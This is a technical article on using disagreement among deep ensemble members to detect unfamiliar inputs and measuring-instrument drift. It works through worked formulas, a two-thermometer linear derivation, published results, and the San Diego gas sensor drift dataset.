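# Ensemble disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar inputs and instrument drift

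## How ensembles disagree and how instruments drift

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models trained for the same task but with different random starts, data orders or data samples. The members usually give nearly the same answer on inputs that resemble the training data, but their answers often spread apart on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The size of this spread is the ensemble disagreement. Engineers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and each member can estimate it alone.

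An operator can compute disagreement without knowing any correct answers. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño prediction, points to operational forecasting as a setting where this matters. Rising disagreement can therefore serve as a warning that conditions have changed. But many models take their inputs from measuring instruments, which age, collect dirt and lose their calibration, so their readings can change even when the quantity being measured has not. It is harder to determine how well disagreement can warn of that kind of change than whether it can flag an unusual photograph.

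### How the members come to differ

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced the form of the method that most later work uses. They trained several copies of one neural network design independently on the same data. Each copy started from different random weights and received the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' predictions, and they recommended five copies by default. Each copy outputs probabilities, or a mean and a variance for a numerical task, so it also estimates the noise in the data.

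Random starts matter because many settings of a neural network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and training from different starting points reaches different ones. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute much of the method's success to this. They also describe variants that use fewer computing resources because their members share most of their weights. In one of these, BatchEnsemble, the members behave almost identically, so their disagreement carries little information.

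An older way to make members differ is to resample the data. Each member is trained on N examples drawn with replacement from a training set of size N. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 63% for large N, so each member misses more than a third of the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt performance and trained every network on the full set.

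Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement each source of variation produces. They trained an ensemble on the full data, then trained another after giving the examples random weights to imitate a fresh draw of the data. They did this ten times (four for the largest task) and split the total disagreement into one part due to random starts and data order and another due to the data sample. The data-sample part was 0.21 times as large as the other part on a collection of small photographs, 0.50 on a much larger photograph collection, 0.55 on skin lesions and 0.42 on news articles. An ordinary deep ensemble misses the data-sample part. It recovered 83% to 94% of the part due to random starts and order, and ranked inputs in much the same way, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. None of the four tasks involved a changed instrument,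 so these figures don't show how well disagreement works as a warning.

The level of disagreement also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the input. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) list batch size, learning rate, weight decay and several other training settings that change how much members disagree, and note that engineers usually choose them without considering this effect. A disagreement of 0.3 therefore means little unless it is compared with a baseline recorded from the same ensemble under known good conditions.

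### Three measures of disagreement

For numerical predictions the usual measure is the variance of the members' predictions. With M members predicting μ₁ to μ_M, and an average prediction μ̄, it is

(1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

Suppose five members predict 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2 and 19.8. Their average is 20.0 and their variance is 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14. For another input, the same five predict 21, 18, 20, 23 and 17. The average is nearly the same, at 19.8, but the variance is 4.56 and the standard deviation about 2.1, so the averages alone would not reveal the disagreement.

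If each member also outputs a noise variance, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction is the average of those noise variances plus the variance of the members' means. If every member outputs a noise variance of 0.25 for both inputs, the total is 0.27 for the input on which they agree and 4.81 for the other. All of the increase comes from disagreement.

For classification, where each member assigns a probability to every class, the standard measure is mutual information. It rests on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

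MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one assigns two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other assigns 10% and 90%. The average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member alone has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If both members assign 50/50, the average has the same entropy of 0.69 nats, but so does each member, and the mutual information is zero. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses and the second to doctors who all decline to make one; a patient should be uncertain in both cases, but for different reasons.

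In their original paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between each member's prediction and the average prediction, summed over all members. This sum equals the mutual information multiplied by M, the number of members.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the fraction of member pairs whose most probable classes differ. If three of five members choose one class and two the other, 6 of the 10 pairs differ, so the fraction is 0.6. This measure ignores how strongly each member favours its choice, so it can disagree with mutual information, as four pairs of members show.

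| Predictions of the two members | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Do the labels differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Tie |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 99/1 and 55/45 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.17 | No |

Mutual information stays low when members' predictions differ but none is confident, as with the 60/40 pair. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss this known weakness and describe an alternative that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. This average responds more strongly to disagreement, but a single near-zero probability can dominate it. When members' predictions are close together, mutual information is in effect a rescaled variance. For two classes, it is roughly the variance of the members' probabilities divided by 2p(1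 − p), where p is the average probability. The same form appears in the large-sample analysis by Jain and Bates. For the 60/40 pair, the formula gives 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, as in the table.

The entropy of the average prediction does not measure disagreement, though authors often report it for that purpose. It is 0.69 for three of the four pairs in the table, including the pair that agrees perfectly. In their best-known experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on images of handwritten digits, tested them on images of letters, and found that this entropy rose on the letters as they added members. This shows that the ensemble became less confident on unfamiliar inputs. To assess disagreement itself, they only inspected by eye which images divided the members most.

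### Why unfamiliar inputs raise disagreement

Training penalises every member for wrong answers on the training examples, so the members give similar answers wherever examples are plentiful. Elsewhere, each member extrapolates in a way that depends on its random start. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that in models that fit their training data exactly, the remaining spread is noise from the random start. A large spread therefore suggests that an input lies away from the training data. This inference is indirect, because no step in the calculation compares the new input with the training inputs, as Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study of engineering simulations at the chip maker NVIDIA. They conclude that one has to test whether members actually diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Members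 can fail to diverge, as in the digit experiment, where the letter they agreed on most was "I", which looks like the digit 1, and every member was wrong. An instrument fault that makes one thing resemble another can also lead the members to agree on a wrong answer.

### Gain, offset and noise

OIML's *instrumental drift* (2022), an entry in the controlled vocabulary of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines drift as a continuous or incremental change in an instrument's indication over time, caused by changes in the instrument's own measuring properties. A sulphur dioxide analyser, for example, drifts when its reading changes at a fixed concentration of the gas. CEOS's *Instrumental drift*, from a satellite-observation glossary, adds that changes in the quantity being measured or in a recognised outside influence do not count. This strict definition would exclude the replacement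 of a sensor. However, gradual drift and a sudden sensor replacement both give a model a different reading for the same true quantity, and instrument drift in the wider sense includes both.

A simple model covers most cases. Let z be the true value and x the reading:

x = g·z + b + ε

Here g is the gain, which is how much the reading changes when the true value changes by one unit. The offset b is a constant error, and ε is random noise that averages to zero. A perfectly adjusted instrument has g = 1 and b = 0. Real instruments may also respond nonlinearly or stop responding above some level, but gain and offset are enough to show the main effects.

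| Event | Gain | Offset | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Changes slowly, often downward | Creeps up or down | Often grows |
| Contamination | Often falls as a film blocks the sensor | May shift | May grow as the signal weakens |
| Recalibration | Jumps back towards 1 | Jumps back towards 0 | Stays the same |
| Replacement | Jumps to the new unit's value | Jumps to the new unit's value | Takes the new unit's level |

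Gain and offset errors can cancel at one temperature, so a check there finds no fault. Suppose a thermometer's gain has fallen to 0.95 and its offset has risen to 1. At a true 20 degrees it reads 0.95 × 20 + 1 = 20, which is correct, but at 40 degrees it reads 39, and at zero it reads 1. If a technician checks it at zero and subtracts 1 from all readings, the offset is corrected, but the thermometer now reads 19 at 20 degrees. Finding both the gain, g, and the offset, b, requires two known values. *drift and stability*, a short guide to measurement practice from organametrisis.gr, warns more generally that re-zeroing shows nothing about the rest of the range, so one needs standards at more than one point.

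Contamination and ageing can cause the same wrong reading but need different remedies. US Geological Survey field staff distinguish them by doing maintenance in a fixed order, described in *USGS Protocols for the Operation of Continuous Water-Quality Monitors* (Wagner, 2012). They read the dirty sensor, clean it, read it again, check its calibration, recalibrate if necessary and take a final reading. They also run a separate field meter alongside it so that they don't mistake a real change in the river during the visit for a sensor fault. The difference between the dirty and clean readings gives the error from fouling. The remaining error is calibration drift, which the Maine environment agency's *Continuous Monitoring SOPs* (Maine DEP, 2016) defines using the cleaned sensor's readings in standard solutions.

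Recalibrating an instrument corrects its readings, but it can also make them differ from the data the model was trained on. If engineers collected the training data with a thermometer that read 2 degrees high, the model learned to work with those high readings. Correcting the thermometer makes every new reading 2 degrees lower than it would have been in the training data.

### Input shift and relation change

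Statisticians describe a prediction task by two distributions. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is how often each answer y is correct for a given x. Input shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Relation change, often called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x). A faulty instrument can change P(x), P(y|x), or both.

A model in a cold store must raise a flag when the true temperature exceeds 8 °C. If the thermometer starts reading 2 degrees too high, all the readings shift up, which changes P(x). P(y|x) changes too, because a reading of 9 used to mean 9 °C and call for a flag, but now means 7 °C and calls for none. If the refrigeration also becomes stronger and lowers the true temperature by 2 degrees as the offset appears, P(x) stays the same and only P(y|x) changes.

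Let h(z) be the correct answer for the true value z, and ignore the noise. The correct answer for reading x is h(x) with a perfect instrument and h((x − b)/g) after drift. The relation between readings and correct answers has changed exactly where these two differ. In the cold store, they differ for readings above 8 and up to 10. A reading of 15 should be flagged with or without the offset. Extra noise also changes the relation, because it makes each reading weaker evidence about the true temperature. Near the threshold, the probability that a flag is correct therefore moves towards a half.

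Research on medical images often classes a change of instrument as input shift alone. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences as a common cause of input shift, which by definition leaves P(y|x) unchanged. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also classes scanner differences this way, yet it describes them as a change in the mapping x = f(z) from a hidden true state z to the image x, while the answer depends on z. In the cold store, a change in that mapping altered the correct answers. The classification can still hold for images, because an image contains thousands of numbers. A scan from a brighter machine may resemble no scan in the old collection, so its correct diagnosis stays the same without contradicting any earlier answer. A temperature reading is a single number, so a shifted reading usually lands on a value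 that already had a meaning. This difference largely determines which drifts raise disagreement.

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the term measurement shift for changes in the measurement system that one can undo by recovering the features the model originally relied on. Their examples include new scanners and different staining of tissue samples. They contrast this with cases where the concept itself has changed, such as two image collections that use "desk chair" for different kinds of object. In the gain-and-offset model, correcting a reading means computing (x − b)/g, which requires knowing g and b. Their method has no reference values, so it adjusts the network until the distribution of its internal features matches the one stored from training. In the cold store with stronger refrigeration,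 those distributions already match, so such a method would leave the 2-degree error in place.

Drift can also affect the instrument that supplies the answers. Suppose a model predicts the sugar content of fruit from a light sensor, and a laboratory analyser provides the recorded values for training and testing. If the analyser's gain slips, the fruit and the light readings stay the same, but the recorded sugar values change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) draws the same distinction for hospitals, between acquisition shift, where the scanner alters the image, and annotation shift, where different grading scales or annotators alter the labels. If the analyser drifts after training, the ensemble's inputs and outputs stay the same, so its disagreement cannot change, but its measured error grows because the recorded values are wrong. If the analyser drifts while the training data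 is being collected, the data contains conflicting values for similar fruit, and every member learns to predict something in between.

### Two meanings of calibration

Instrument calibration means checking or adjusting an instrument against a known standard, such as a solution of known acidity. Confidence calibration means that the probabilities a model assigns to its predictions match how often those predictions are correct. For example, about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that this is separate from accuracy, since an accurate model can still assign the wrong confidence to its predictions.

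Confidence calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 are right, the gap is 0.15. If it makes another 100 at 60% and 60 are right, that gap is zero, and the expected calibration error is 0.075. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result depends on the choice of bins. Calculating it also requires the correct answers, which measuring disagreement does not.

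Instrument drift can ruin a model's confidence calibration without changing the model. Before the cold-store thermometer drifted, a model that flagged a reading of 9 with 95% confidence might have been right 95% of the time. After the drift, it flags the same reading with the same confidence but is usually wrong. Each ensemble member also gives the same output for that reading as before, so their disagreement is unchanged.

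Temperature scaling, the common fix for poor confidence calibration, divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on data with known answers, to make all its probabilities either more or less extreme. Heiss and colleagues point out that standard methods of this kind cannot change which inputs rank as more uncertain than others. Their method adds a second constant that stretches or shrinks the distance between each ensemble member's raw scores and the average. This can enlarge a disagreement that is too small, but if the members give identical scores, the disagreement stays at zero whatever the constant.

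## Which drifts raise disagreement: a two-sensor example

For linear models, one can calculate exactly which drifts raise disagreement. In Young's formula, the variance of the members' predictions at an input equals α² times the squared length of the part of the input outside the span of the training data, where α is the scale of the random starting weights. The span contains every input that one can make by scaling and adding training inputs. An input inside the span produces no disagreement, even if the prediction is wrong.

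### Deriving the formula

A linear model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction for the input x is x·w, where w is the list of weights. The rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, and y is the list of correct answers, free of noise. There are fewer training examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit all the examples. Each ensemble member starts from weights w₀ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α. It then takes very small steps down the gradient of the squared error, ½‖Xw − y‖².

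That gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the member's current error on it. Every training step therefore moves the weights in a direction inside the span. The part of w₀ at right angles to the span never changes, because it has no effect on any training example.

Training ends when the member fits every example. Only one set of weights inside the span does so, namely w_fit = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. If there were two, their difference would lie inside the span and also be at right angles to every training input, which is true only of zero. All members therefore finish with the same weights inside the span and keep their own random weights outside it:

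w = w_fit + Pw₀

Here P removes whatever part of a vector lies inside the span. A member's prediction for a new input x is then

x·w = x·w_fit + (Px)·w₀

The first term is the same for every member. The second is a sum of independent normal values, each multiplied by one entry of Px, so its variance is α²‖Px‖², which does not depend on the correct answer for x.

Young checked the formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members and 11 values of α between about 0.03 and 10. The measured variances differed from the formula's values by a median of 1.9%.

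### Two thermometers that always agreed

Suppose two thermometers measure the same true temperature z, and a model learns to predict z from both readings. Both worked perfectly during training, so every training input had the form (z, z), and the span is the line where the two readings are equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The shared part, w_fit, is (0.5, 0.5), so a large ensemble's average prediction is the mean of the two readings. Each member's random start leaves it with slightly more weight on one thermometer and the same amount less on the other.

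Now let the thermometers acquire offsets b₁ and b₂. The part of the input outside the line has squared length (b₁ − b₂)²/2, which gives

error of the average prediction = (b₁ + b₂)/2

standard deviation of the members = α|b₁ − b₂|/√2

The error depends on the sum of the offsets, and the disagreement depends on their difference, so neither determines the other. The table shows four cases at a true value of 10.

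| Drift | Readings | Average prediction | Error | Standard deviation, α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One sensor +2 | 12 and 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Both sensors +2 | 12 and 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One +2, the other −2 | 12 and 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

Common drift causes the largest error but no disagreement. It can happen when two sensors from the same batch age alike or when a technician adjusts both against the same faulty standard. Disagreement is largest when the two offsets are opposite and cancel, which leaves no error in the prediction. The disagreement is then a false alarm about the prediction, but it would still be useful to a maintenance crew because both thermometers have drifted.

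Changing α rescales the ensemble's disagreement but doesn't change the error. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the single drifting sensor if α were 0.1 or 1, but miss it if α were 0.01. Young compares the ensemble's variance with the correct Bayesian variance, which is τ²‖Px‖² if one's beliefs about the true weights before seeing any data have a standard deviation of τ. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this, so it is correct only if α equals τ. But the factor is the same for every input, so a poor choice of α does not change how inputs rank by uncertainty.

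Changes in gain follow the same pattern. If both gains fall to 0.9, both thermometers read 9, and the members agree on a prediction that is 1 too low. If only one gain falls to 0.9, the error is 0.5 and, with α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the members' predictions is 0.07. If a power failure sends both readings to zero, every member predicts zero. Extra noise raises disagreement if it is independent in the two sensors. Noise with standard deviation σ in each sensor produces an average variance of α²σ² across the members' predictions.

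The same geometry applies when engineers calibrate networked sensors against one another. *On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (2022) describes true signals as lying in a known subspace, like the line of equal readings. A projection that turns every true signal into zero then leaves only the part of the sensors' errors that lies outside the subspace. According to *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018), this kind of calibration, without a reference, determines the sensors' parameters only up to a common factor and loses all information about offsets. A reference measurement supplies the missing information.

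The example also relies on the two thermometers having agreed exactly during training. Suppose instead the training set had two examples, with readings of 10 and 10 at a true value of 10, and readings of 20.1 and 19.9 at a true value of 20. These two inputs span the whole plane, so only the weights 0.5 and 0.5 fit both. Fully trained members would be identical, and if one sensor drifted by +2, they would all be wrong by 1 without disagreeing.

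Few training runs would get that far. The two sensors' readings differ so little in these examples that gradient descent corrects the members' differences about 250,000 times more slowly than it learns from what the readings have in common. Most of the differences from the members' random starts would remain unless the run were extremely long. So the ensemble's ability to warn of a single drifting sensor may depend on when an engineer stops the training.

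### The limit on any score computed from inputs

When both thermometers drift by +2, a plot of their readings over time would show a rise, but not whether the thermometers or the temperature had changed. Disagreement misses the rise because it depends only on the difference between the sensors. A relation change that leaves the input distribution unchanged is even harder to detect, because no score computed from the inputs can register it. This happened in the cold store when stronger refrigeration hid the thermometer's offset.

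The proof covers any alarm that sounds when a score passes a threshold, provided a fixed rule computes the score from the inputs. The score could be a trained ensemble's disagreement or its average over a month. Whether the alarm sounds depends only on the inputs, so the probability that it sounds depends only on their distribution. If the change leaves that distribution the same, the probability of an alarm also stays the same. An alarm that sounds on 5% of normal days will also sound on 5% of days after the change, which is no better than picking days at random.

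Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a study of models that rank stocks, proves a version that also covers partial changes in the inputs. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed periods that an alarm flags and the share of unchanged periods that it leaves alone. If the alarm sounds with probability p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, the balanced accuracy is ½(1 + p₁ − p₀). The difference p₁ − p₀ cannot exceed δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions give to any single event. Therefore

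balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

With δ at zero, no alarm beats guessing, and with δ at 0.1 the best possible alarm reaches 55%. Sanderink explicitly applies this bound to disagreement between fixed models. The bound concerns the joint distribution of all the inputs, so δ is above zero if two thermometers each keep their usual range of readings but stop matching each other. The models' disagreement can then rise.

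Sanderink tested the bound on photographs, using the average of a score that predicts a model's error on each image rather than ensemble disagreement. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found that pure relation change moved every label-free measure by exactly zero. The 0.500 and the zero were certain in advance, because identical inputs produce identical scores. They show that the software behaved correctly but add little to the proof.

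Sanderink's stock data are a less artificial test. Averages of the input-only scores separated bad trading days from good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A monitor based mainly on how well earlier rankings had turned out reached 0.72, but it had to wait 20 trading days for each result.

The literature uses other names for these changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls input shift "virtual drift" and relation change "real drift". *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds "mixture drift", in which both occur, and notes that only virtual and mixture drift can be detected without labels. Most instrument drift is mixture drift, so the proof seldom rules out detection, though data from a particle accelerator show the limit in practice. When the inputs do change, the open question is whether the ensemble's members respond differently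 from one another.

### How far the formula carries over to neural networks

Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, used this to work out where an ensemble's variance comes from. A trained network's prediction equals its random starting function's output plus a correction that makes it fit the training examples. At infinite width, the variance depends on the new input and the training inputs but not on the training answers, just as in the linear formula. At finite width, the variance has further terms, some of which depend on the training answers, and these further terms shrink in proportion as the width grows. In a small example, one component of the variance grew with the distance from the training points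 and another varied with the angle to them.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied models in which only the last layer learns and the earlier layers stay random. When such models have more features than training examples, the variance across members equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. They conclude that this variance generally has no standard statistical meaning as uncertainty, which agrees with Young's result that it comes from the training procedure. The variance can still serve as an alarm without being statistically correct, as long as it rises when the instrument drifts.

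### Members that agree because training succeeded

Training can also remove disagreement. Young proves that if training brings every member to the same best prediction, any reasonable measure of disagreement falls to zero, however large the true epistemic uncertainty is.

In the experiment that illustrates this, the answer depends on a hidden coin flip. The answer is 1 with a probability of 90% after heads and 10% after tails. The networks receive 12 random bits that carry no information about the coin. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.693 nats when the coin flip is unknown and 0.325 nats when it is known. The true epistemic term is the difference, 0.368 nats, and more training on such data does not reduce it.

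Young trained an ensemble of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. After 10 training steps, the mutual information between members averaged 0.231 nats, which reflected their random starts. After 30,000 steps, it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value. The networks had all learned to predict close to 50/50, the best possible prediction without seeing the coin.

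An unrecorded instrument setting could have the same effect as the coin. If half the training records came from each of two settings and the readings did not reveal which, every member would learn the same compromise. However, Young trained the networks on fresh random examples at every step, whereas most deep ensembles train repeatedly on one fixed dataset. Young considers the linear formula the closer model of training on a fixed dataset.

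Ensemble members can make nearly the same predictions on fixed datasets too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that combine information from neighbouring points in a graph. The members had different weights but computed almost the same function. In classification, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. The members continued to agree under input shift, even as their errors grew. The paper attributes this partly to smoothing, which limits how far members can differ. This could matter for sensor networks, where such models are a natural choice.

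### Members that make the same mistake

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer because of how neural networks extrapolate. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. The output of such a network is made of straight-line pieces, which can closely approximate a curve where there are training data. Beyond the data, the network continues its last straight piece indefinitely.

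Suppose several such networks learn x² for values of x between −3 and 3. The slope of the curve at 3 is 6, so beyond that point each network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 they predict about 27, but the correct answer is 36. If their final slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, their predictions there have a standard deviation of only 0.3, while all are wrong by about 9. The networks agree because the training data fixed the slope at the edge for all of them.

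Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured this effect with a quantity that falls with the square of distance, as gravity does. They divided the ensemble's disagreement by its error. At distances outside the training range, the error was 2.42 and the ratio was 0.09, so the error was about 11 times as large as the disagreement. Disagreement well above its baseline might still trigger an alarm, but its size would understate the error.

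A second experiment by Rocha and colleagues shows that disagreement can also rank inputs in the wrong order. They trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4. Because the function repeats, the training data covered the values needed for 56.3% of the test points, and a program that recovered the formula predicted those points almost perfectly. The networks' average error was more than 4 both on those points and on the rest, although the function only ranges from −1 to 1. The networks disagreed more on the covered points (0.78 against 0.57) because those points were farther from the training region.

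Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about straight-line extrapolation to networks that predict unbounded numbers and do not normalise their internal signals. They cite earlier work in which networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tended towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar. If the ensemble's members approach similar constants, they also agree, and an operator is less likely to suspect a plausible constant than a runaway prediction.

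### How well disagreement ranks errors

Disagreement does rise with error in some applications. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes an ensemble of five networks that predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion device will become unstable. The networks' disagreement rose with distance from the training data (rank correlation 0.73). The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. But the inputs did not include instrument drift, and the uncertainty estimate leaves out errors in reconstructing the plasma's state from measurements.

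The size of the shift seems to affect how well disagreement tracks error, though not in a consistent direction. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, Doyle (2025) trained five networks to estimate how much a treatment would help each individual, using three artificial datasets with different degrees of input shift. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.83 under strong shift, but only 0.04 under both moderate and mild shift. Doyle suggests that the networks learned different functions where data were scarce and almost the same function elsewhere. Randomly switching off parts of a single network instead gave correlations of 0.45, 0.21 and 0.42 on the same datasets.

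If Doyle's explanation is right, disagreement is less useful as an early warning, because instrument drift usually starts small. But the comparison does not isolate the size of the shift. The datasets have different mathematical formulas, which may account for some of the contrast, and Doyle elsewhere describes the shift in the second dataset as strong.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. The experiment used five world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, to predict the movements of a simulated running animal. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions like those in training and 0.027 (with a 95% interval that included zero) for random actions. In a follow-up that varied the starting situation and the actions separately, the correlation weakened as either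 moved away from the training data.

The signal did not always fail in Vakalis's tests. In two other families of world models, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations. Adding a measure of distance from the training data, with its weight fixed in advance, helped slightly in the original family but lowered the correlations in these two to 0.756 and 0.388.

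Doyle's ensemble ranked errors well only under the strongest shift, while Vakalis's original ensemble did so only near its training data. An engineer therefore can't predict from the size of a drift alone whether disagreement will reveal it, and has to test the ensemble on the kinds of drift its instruments are likely to undergo.

### Assumptions behind the warning

Using disagreement as a warning of harmful drift requires several conditions:

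1. The drift produces inputs unlike those in the training data. Offsets shared by all the sensors may not.
2. The training data leave the members free to differ on those inputs, and training stops before it removes their differences.
3. The members extrapolate differently. Tangsali and colleagues warn that members with highly correlated predictions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when the prediction they share is inaccurate.
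4. The members are separate models. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a model of a robot's movements whose ensemble members shared most of their layers. Training separate members roughly halved the overconfidence at a horizon of 100 steps, but the ensemble remained overconfident by a factor of 5.2. Its one-standard-deviation intervals contained the true value 15% of the time instead of 68%.
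5. There are enough members. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, note that small ensembles add sampling error to the mutual information. In a linear model, the weights of five members can differ in at most four independent directions. If the training data leave ten directions free, there are drifts in at least six independent directions to which all five members respond identically.
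6. The baseline comes from the same trained ensemble.
7. Any change in the relation between readings and correct answers comes with a change in the distribution of the readings.
8. For the drifts that actually occur, larger disagreement goes with larger error. Checking this requires cases with known answers.

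## Gas sensors recorded over 36 months

Testing a drift warning requires data from an instrument that actually aged, along with the correct answer for each measurement. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, produced such data by exposing the same 16 gas sensors to six known gases over 36 months. Several groups have since used the data to study how drift affects models and their uncertainty scores.

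### How metal-oxide gas sensors work and age

Such a sensor detects gas with a film of metal oxide, often tin oxide. A built-in heater keeps the film between 150 and 450 °C, according to the review *Innovations in Air Quality Monitoring* (2025). *Microhotplates for Metal Oxide Semiconductor Gas Sensor Applications* describes how oxygen from the air settles on the film and traps electrons, which raises the film's electrical resistance. Ethanol or carbon monoxide reacts with this oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance drops. Nitrogen dioxide traps more electrons and raises the resistance further.

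Many gases lower a sensor's resistance, so a single sensor can't distinguish between them. An electronic nose combines several sensors that respond to each gas in different proportions, and a classifier learns the pattern for each gas. The sensors are cheap, so they are attractive for air-quality networks.

The reactions that make the film sensitive also degrade it. The 2022 review *Metal oxide semiconducting nanomaterials for air quality gas sensors* attributes drift mainly to oxygen that slowly diffuses from the surface into the oxide. Heat also makes the film's grains fuse and grow, which changes the response. Siloxanes, silicon compounds found in cosmetics, cleaning agents and plastics, can poison the film. *New Digital Metal-Oxide (MOx) Sensor Platform* describes a large loss of sensitivity to organic vapours and a much slower response. A model with only gain and offset can describe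 the lost sensitivity as a fall in gain, but it can't describe the slower response, which changes the shape of the signal over time.

Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, call ageing and poisoning first-order drift, and the effects of uncontrolled temperature and humidity second-order drift. The two are hard to separate outside a laboratory. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* followed one electronic nose from 2009 to 2017. Its resistances drifted for years before stabilizing, and they also varied in yearly and daily cycles. A monitor that compares July with January could therefore raise an alarm because of seasonal variation.

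### The San Diego dataset

*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the experiment, which used an array of 16 sensors, four of each of four commercial models, in a 60-millilitre chamber. For each measurement, the system passed clean air over the sensors for 50 seconds, then one gas for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds. The gases were ethanol, ethylene, ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone and toluene, at many concentrations.

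The researchers reduced each sensor's signal to eight numbers, or features. Two describe the size of the resistance change, one in absolute terms and one relative to the starting level. The other six describe how quickly the signal rose and fell. To get them, the researchers passed the resistance x through the filter

y[k] = (1 − α)·y[k−1] + α·(x[k] − x[k−1])

and kept the largest value of y during the rise and the smallest during the fall, for α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A small α gives the filter a long memory. Eight features from each of 16 sensors make 128 per measurement, and there are 13,910 measurements in all.

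The dataset's official page, Vergara's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), gives the recording period as January 2007 to February 2011. That is 50 calendar months, although the page gives the total as 36 and numbers the months accordingly. The researchers grouped the measurements into ten batches of very unequal size.

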